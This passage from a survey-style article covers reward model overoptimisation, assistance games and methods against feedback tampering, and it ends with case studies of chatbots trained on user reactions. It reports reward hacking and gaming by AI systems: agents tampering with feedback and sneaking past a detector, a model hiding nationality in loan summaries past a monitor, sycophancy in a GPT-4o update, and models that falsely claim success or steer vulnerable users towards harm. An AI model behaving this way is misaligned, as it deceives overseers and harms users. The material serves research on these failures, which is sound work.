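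Because of the logarithm, the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the paper's upper limit on the gain would rise by only 38 per cent between 1,000 and 1 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, and held when they added noise to the preferences or changed the method of optimisation. The close fit is more surprising than the formula, because the theory behind it treats the qualities of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution.

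Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without fitting a reward model first, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The policy optimises an objective inferred from a limited set of comparisons, even though no separate network represents it.

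### Refreshing the reward model

An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. The formula also implies that four reward models used in turn could achieve four times the maximum gain of one. This is optimistic because it assumes every stage starts with as much room for improvement as the first. The researchers expected the result to hold only up to some number of stages.

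Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy in a simulated benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the result depended on which policy each round started from, and with some starting policies, training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

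Newer methods update the reward during training instead of between rounds. *CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, continually refits the reward model on the generator's latest samples. The paper argues that the main fault of a fixed reward model is a lack of supervision on the new kinds of samples that optimisation produces, rather than inaccuracy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model looks for new hacking patterns in the policy's responses and writes rules against them. A judge then checks later responses against these rules.

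These methods turn a one-way process into a feedback loop. Like retraining on approved loans, the loop corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, because underrated responses seldom appear in the new comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the policy and its evaluator may converge on a form of hacking that is harder to detect. Repeated retraining will not help the reward model detect a trick that the judge making the comparisons cannot detect.

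### One policy that learns and acts

Updating the reward model still leaves learning and acting as separate stages. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for a single policy that both learns and acts. The policy treats the person as part of its environment and the person's goal as a hidden fact about that environment.

The paper describes a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't answer questions. A policy that combines learning and acting can make the crust straight away, because every pie needs one, and ask about the filling later. It needs to know how the person disposes of spoiled food only if some ingredients have spoiled. If the person comes home and starts cutting up apples, the robot can learn which pie they want without asking.

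A small calculation shows how much the timing of questions can matter. Suppose ten questions about a person's preferences might be relevant to a task, but only one will turn out to matter, and nobody knows in advance which. Each question has two equally likely answers. Asking a question reduces the reward by 1, and acting on the wrong answer reduces it by 30.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
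| Ask nothing and guess | 15 |
| Ask five of the questions in advance | 12.5 |
| Ask all ten in advance | 10 |
| Wait until the relevant question is clear, then ask it | 1 |

If the penalty for a wrong guess were only 8, the average penalty for guessing would be 4, and a system that had to finish learning first would do best to ask nothing. The penalty for waiting would still be 1. The advantage of waiting depends on the person being available later and on the task allowing a delay. If the person were about to board a plane, the robot would have to ask in advance too.

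A two-stage system could imitate this behaviour by returning to its learning stage whenever a new question arose. But it would need a rule for when to return and what to do in the meantime, and finding the best rule means solving the joined problem of learning and decision-making. Planning around future feedback also creates a risk, because a policy that foresees how its actions affect the feedback could choose actions that steer the feedback.

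### The assistance game

The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, which researchers have also studied as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a person, H, and an assistant, R, who share one reward. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s, and a set of possible actions for each player
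- a hidden goal, θ, which chance selects at the start together with the first state, and which only the person knows
- a reward at each step, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on both players' actions and on the goal
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the two actions
- a discount factor, γ, which can make later rewards count for less

The person's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy, π_R(a_R | h), depends only on the history h of earlier states and actions, together with the current state. Together they try to maximise

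J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

If the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state. It is a form of dual control in which the person's goal is the unknown parameter.

RLHF rewards the policy for any response that people or the reward model overrate. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true goal, so fooling the person doesn't increase it. This protection holds by definition inside the game, but after deployment no one can show the assistant its true reward, and it has to infer the goal from what the person does. The protection then depends on how accurately the assistant models the way people act on their goals.

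### An assistant that builds houses

Researchers had previously solved only very small assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one, modelled on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. They build in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten types of block (counting air). Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

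An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing, because early in training an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly loses points when it touches a block. Even an improved version built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero trains a neural network to output its own next action, the value of the current situation, and predictions of the goal and the person's next action. It uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves before acting. With the same simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

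So the algorithm succeeded partly by separating the prediction of the goal from the choice of action. It still combines learning with acting, because its search accounts for how the person will respond to each move and its network keeps updating its prediction of the goal as they play. Using separate parts can make learning easier without forcing the system to settle on an objective before it acts.

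The researchers then used a more realistic simulated person to compare it with assistants trained by more familiar methods. One resembled autocomplete tools for programmers and acted only when confident about what the person would do next. Another also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants, and rated the assistants' helpfulness out of 5.

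| Assistant | House completed | Actions by simulated person | Built by assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

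The comparison has two weaknesses. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as the researchers could run. The experiment also had no full RLHF baseline because, Laidlaw and colleagues explain, people would struggle to judge single actions out of context, such as moving left instead of up. The experiment therefore shows that a joined assistant can work in a complicated setting, but not that it would beat a chatbot trained with RLHF.

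They suggest testing that with chat messages as the actions, a written task description as the hidden goal, and a language model as the user. A second model, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. But the judge would be another learned estimate of success, and strong optimisation could find its errors too.

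### What an assistant can provably learn

AssistanceZero has no performance guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proved the first guarantees for efficient learning in a simpler, repeated game. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

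The main difficulty is that the person and the assistant have to agree on what the person's actions mean. If each of ten preferences calls for a different response, the person can signal each preference with a different action, but this works only if the assistant interprets the actions the same way. With ten preferences and ten possible actions for both the person and the assistant, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies.

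The researchers measured the shortfall against 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the total reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, this shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Halving the bound on that average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance how sequences of the person's actions will indicate the assistant's policy, the bound on the total shortfall falls to about √T, and halving the bound on the average takes only four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the best pair's reward than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that seem to have none.

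These results assume that the person follows a particular learning algorithm, which is a strong requirement. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which avoids the main difficulty of learning from human feedback. The preferences may change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning when the preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

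### Objections to assistance games

Researchers long considered large assistance games computationally intractable, because an assistant would have to weigh every possible goal and every way it might learn more. AssistanceZero avoids this by using a network to approximate the probabilities of different goals. The network predicts which type of block belongs at each of 1,100 positions, which takes 11,000 probabilities rather than one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. After training, the assistant did just as well with search switched off, so the network had already learned what it needed from planning. This approach overcomes the computational problem for building houses from a known collection of plans, but nobody has a similar list of the goals that people bring to a general-purpose assistant.

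An assistant also needs an accurate model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people with real players. Those that only maximised their reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Imitating people gave good predictions, but simulated people that did nothing else built too slowly because their small mistakes accumulated. The best approach combined imitation with planning and used recordings of just five people, which was enough in a game where everyone wants to finish the house and can see its design.

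People are often still learning what they want, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods that treat their choices as nearly optimal can then fail. For example, someone who tries a new restaurant may be exploring, but an assistant that takes the visit as proof of a preference would keep booking that restaurant. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a person and a robot can learn very efficiently together if the person uses actions as signals. But the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets those signals differently from how the person meant them.

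One reply is to avoid inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on what happens next. The method beat earlier ones on synthetic tests and also worked in a cooperative cooking game. But having more influence doesn't always help people, because they can make mistakes with it, such as deleting the wrong folder.

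### When the assistant stops asking

Hadfield-Menell shows that uncertainty about what people value gives a system a reason to seek supervision. The most serious safety objection is that this reason can disappear as the system learns and becomes confident.

Suppose an assistant is considering an action that is worth 10 to the person if they want it and −10 if they don't. The assistant assigns probability q to the person wanting it. It can ask first, which lowers the final value by 1, and the person will answer correctly.

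- Acting without asking is worth 20q − 10 on average.
- Asking first is worth 10q − 1, because the assistant then acts only if the person agrees.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.

Asking is best when q is between 0.1 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the assistant acts on its own. If its belief is justified, the person would want this, since few people would keep an assistant that never stopped asking. But acting without asking is dangerous when the assistant is more confident than it should be.

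Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the person wants the action, then sees them make four choices consistent with wanting it. It treats each choice as independent evidence that doubles the odds. The odds reach 16 to 1, which makes q about 94 per cent, and the assistant stops asking. But if the person made the last three choices out of habit, those choices add nothing to the first. The correct odds are only 2 to 1, so q should be 67 per cent. Acting is then worth 3.3 on average and asking 5.7. By acting, the assistant also gives up the answer that could have corrected it.

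More data won't necessarily solve this. Hadfield-Menell proved that if a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can indefinitely keep taking worse actions than necessary. For example, a navigation system that considers only time and fuel will never learn that its user wants to avoid driving past a school, however many journeys it records. It will explain the detours in terms of time and fuel, and may become confident in a wrong explanation.

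One response is to make the assistant also uncertain about whether its model of the person is right. It then keeps asking for longer and interrupts people more, but its uncertainty still can't cover every omission that nobody has thought of. Hadfield-Menell also proposes letting people revise the objective over time, and penalising large effects on the world. A developer could also require approval for irreversible actions, whatever the assistant believes. This rule doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of its own reliability, so it still works when that estimate is wrong.

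## Incentives to influence the learning signal

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it can score well by steering its learning towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. This is the main argument against joining learning to decision-making. A system that keeps the two separate has no incentive to distort the data it learns from, though the data may still be distorted.

### Choosing which parent to ask

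*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child will get a reward of 10 with the banker's goal and only 1 with the doctor's. Whether the child can exploit this by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say.

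| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, since both reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | It can change the goal, but not the chance of each goal | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the goal | Riggable |

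To define these terms, let h be the complete history of what the system did and observed, μ a possible state of the world, and R a possible reward function. Learning is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all possible μ

The world alone then determines the right goal, and the history only provides evidence about which world the system is in. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about the right goal, but not what that goal is. An assistance game has this property by design, because the person's goal is drawn at random before the assistant acts.

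Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over all the histories a policy might produce, is the same for every policy. This weaker condition still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and gets a reward if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the program swaps them, so the learning is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

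### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable learning can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the goal.

| | Reward under the banker's goal | Reward under the doctor's goal | Goal adopted | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

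Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child asks the mother because her answer leads to the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues proved that with unriggable learning, the best policy never involves a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also proved that with any riggable process, the best policy would involve such a loss under some relabelling of the reward functions.

The researchers trained agents in a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave both goals equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and scored the agents by it.

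| Parents' answers | What the riggable or influenceable agent learned to do | Its true reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walk to the mother for an answer it could predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoid both parents and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

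In the second row, the agent avoided asking because either answer would have removed the half-weight it still gave to banking. It expected 4.9 by its own measure.

Designers can remove the incentive to influence the learning signal by defining the goal with a counterfactual. A system told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own note. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the system on, forging a note does not change the goal. Designers can do this for any learning process by choosing a default policy and defining the goal as whatever the process would have learned under that policy. The agents that earned the best rewards in the table used this method, with walking to the mother as the default.

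The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the system runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". This conflicts with Hadfield-Menell's proposal to let people revise an objective over time. A designer who wants to be able to correct a system's goal has to accept some risk that the system will influence the corrections.

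### Short horizons and hidden incentives

A simpler remedy is to score each action only on its immediate result, so that the system gains nothing from changing later data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how reliable this is. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents a crash. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner does not respond to it, even though doing so would improve performance.

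In one of two small unit tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes all the variation from the other at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and, if the other number has a variance of 1, subtracts 1 from it at the next step. A learner that considers only its current error should predict zero for both.

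The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

An agent that defects gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. An agent with a short horizon should therefore defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates with its future self.

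Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed, although each one still learned only from its immediate results. A learner that happens to cooperate for several rounds improves its own position, so the outer loop copies it. This can happen even when the outer loop judges learners on a single round, because a habitual cooperator has usually cooperated in the previous round and scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −½.

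Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw were more likely to return. Population-based training made 20 recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, it increased these shifts only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Context swapping had little effect on the shifts.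 The researchers think it is unsuited to this setting because the copies' user populations diverge, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

The shifts were built into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify them but not how large they are on real platforms. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its recommender performs best after a month could create a similar outer loop, even if each version predicts only the next click.

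### Simulated changes in users' preferences

Recommenders that optimise long-term engagement clearly have this incentive. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated one that recommended political content. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new opinions would engage them more reliably.

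Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how preferences would develop under the new recommender. They then compared these with the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. If a user would value the recommended items at 9 under the new recommender's influence but at only 4 after random recommendations, the gap of 5 is a warning that the recommender may be creating the tastes it satisfies.

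In their evaluation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35 per cent worse than a short-horizon one, which scored 40 per cent worse than one they had penalised for causing such gaps. The short-horizon recommender also pushed users towards one kind of preference, though less strongly than the long-term one did. A short horizon removes the incentive to change people's preferences, but the system may still change them by accident.

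The penalty also discourages harmless changes. A listener who discovers jazz through a recommender and is glad of it would look much like one who had been manipulated.

### Decoupled approval

Short horizons also fail when an action can immediately corrupt its own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remove a second link, between the action a system takes and the feedback it learns from. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

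Suppose a supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the system receives at that step. If the policy tampers half the time, the average recorded ratings are:

| Rated action | Rating the action taken | Rating an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupling, tampering inflates both ratings equally, so working stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that, assuming equal inflation, the expected policy update is the same as it would be without tampering.

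The researchers tested the method in a 3D game in which agents collected apples. The game recorded feedback as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent could change its score by pushing one. The table shows how often agents tampered with the feedback and how well they did at the real task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
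| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-horizon approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without stopping the episode 46 per cent of the time. Agents with short-horizon approval did not seek out the blocks, but tampered when they came across them. The approval results in the table are for policy-gradient methods. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

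Decoupling reduced performance only slightly in this game, partly because the supervisor was unusually well informed, as its approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the long-term effects of actions that the system never took. The proof also fails if an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. An assistant's flattery would do this if it made a user rate flattery more favourably without improving their ratings of other behaviour as much.

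### Myopic optimisation with foresight from the overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method for language-model agents called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + overseer's approval

In MONA, approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later. An agent can therefore learn to make long-term plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer. MONA prevents a good later result from reinforcing an earlier action that nobody understood.

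The MONA paper reports experiments in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

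In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For one applicant whose income barely exceeded their expenses, the model noted a low ratio of debt to income when the applicant was Welsh, but warned of an "extremely low margin" when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. A monitor rarely detected any mention of nationality. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

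The third setting was a grid in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. Agents with longer planning horizons learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA didn't.

This protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision was used as the approval. The summaries again contained hidden signals, because those that conveyed nationality led to decisions that scored better.

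MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 as an example, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder until they understood its strength. With perfect approval, MONA would lose nothing. If the approval accurately reflects an expert's future prospects, MONA does at least as well as that expert. In practice, the researchers expected a loss of performance and did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems.

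MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. An agent still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action, so designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

### Removing the incentive without ignoring the effect

Short horizons can also remove useful incentives. A lender that counts only immediate profit has no reason to make exploratory loans, unless a supervisor approves them for the information they provide. Ideally, a system would benefit from learning more but not from steering what it learns in a particular direction, and accurate learning can achieve this.

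Suppose half of a repair shop's customers want a quick fix and half want a thorough repair. An assistant asks each customer which they want, then orders that job. A quick fix earns 10 if the customer wanted one, a thorough repair earns 1 if the customer wanted one, and the wrong job earns nothing. Customers always answer a neutral question truthfully, but a leading question persuades 40 per cent of those who want a thorough repair to ask for a quick fix.

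The shop never finds out what customers really wanted, so it trains the assistant on the reward the learner estimates from their answers. The table shows the average estimate for different beliefs about how persuasive the leading question is.

| Share the learner thinks the question persuades | Estimated reward, neutral question | Estimated reward, leading question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
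| 20% | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 40% (correct) | 5.5 | 5.3 |

If the learner does not account for the persuasion, training favours the leading question, although its true reward is only 5.3. If the learner fully accounts for it, an answer of "quick fix" to the leading question implies only a 71 per cent chance that the customer wants one. The assistant then does best to ask the neutral question, because the answer is more informative.

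Separation is therefore harmful in the learner when it treats answers that the system influenced as independent evidence, but protective in the actor's reward when influencing the answers earns nothing. A system can have the protection without the harm, and in this example the learner's correction provides the protection.

But the correction has to be accurate. At 20 per cent, the leading question still benefits the system, and trial-and-error training can find it without anyone planning it. Short horizons, decoupled approval and MONA don't depend on knowing how persuasive a question is, so they can limit what the system gains from errors in the correction. They don't correct the data, though, and a short-horizon system may still ask leading questions by accident. Designers therefore have reason to combine these methods with a learner that accounts for the system's influence. The correction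 is hardest to get right when the system can influence the people who judge it, as a chatbot trained on its users' ratings can.

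## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on users' reactions

Companies usually pay people to compare a language model's responses, but some also train on users' reactions. These reactions cost nothing to collect and come from real tasks, but the model can influence the people who give them. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice often hopes to hear that they are right, and the chatbot can tailor its response to what they have written.

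### From a reaction to a new model

Three companies have described how they train on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Meta's chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has written about its autocomplete model in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) and its coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

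| Product | Reaction | How it becomes reward | Pace of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One of several weighted signals | Five major updates in about a year |
| Meta AI | A heart on a message | A reward model predicts the chance of a heart | One or two days of training per version |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Positive or negative reward | 1.5 to 2 hours |
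| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work, such as keeping an edit | Software converts them into reward signals | As little as five hours |

Users of each new model supply the data for the next round of training. A short cycle keeps the training data close to the model's current behaviour, but leaves little time to notice harm that develops slowly. If a problem took a week to detect, Cursor could release more than 30 versions of Composer in that time.

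### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 1 message in 1,000. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, whether it had upset the user or the user had not bothered to react.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but gave different weights to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

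| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often gave one as they ended a conversation. The reward model therefore gave goodbyes high scores even when the user hadn't finished. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

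The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But none of those models had been trained directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show how well the score would predict hearts once a model was optimised for it.

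### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model used by ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "too sycophantic and annoying".

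OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, more tentative account, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have increased sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

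Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.5 more than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts this lead by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. Testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

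The A/B test could not have corrected the reward, because the test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people prefer flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on all three.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases. In its first account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

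Favourable reactions had already been misleading before the April update. In their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

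Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes usage a doubtful measure of how much a chatbot helps people. It does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because people who are struggling may turn to a chatbot more.

### Experiments with simulated users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far training on user feedback could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

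1. The model responds to simulated users in situations written by another model.
2. A language model playing the user rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers update the model with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired comparisons.

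They used four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage habits such as drug use or theft |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
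| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so these results didn't depend on long-term planning.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable and gave the model background notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

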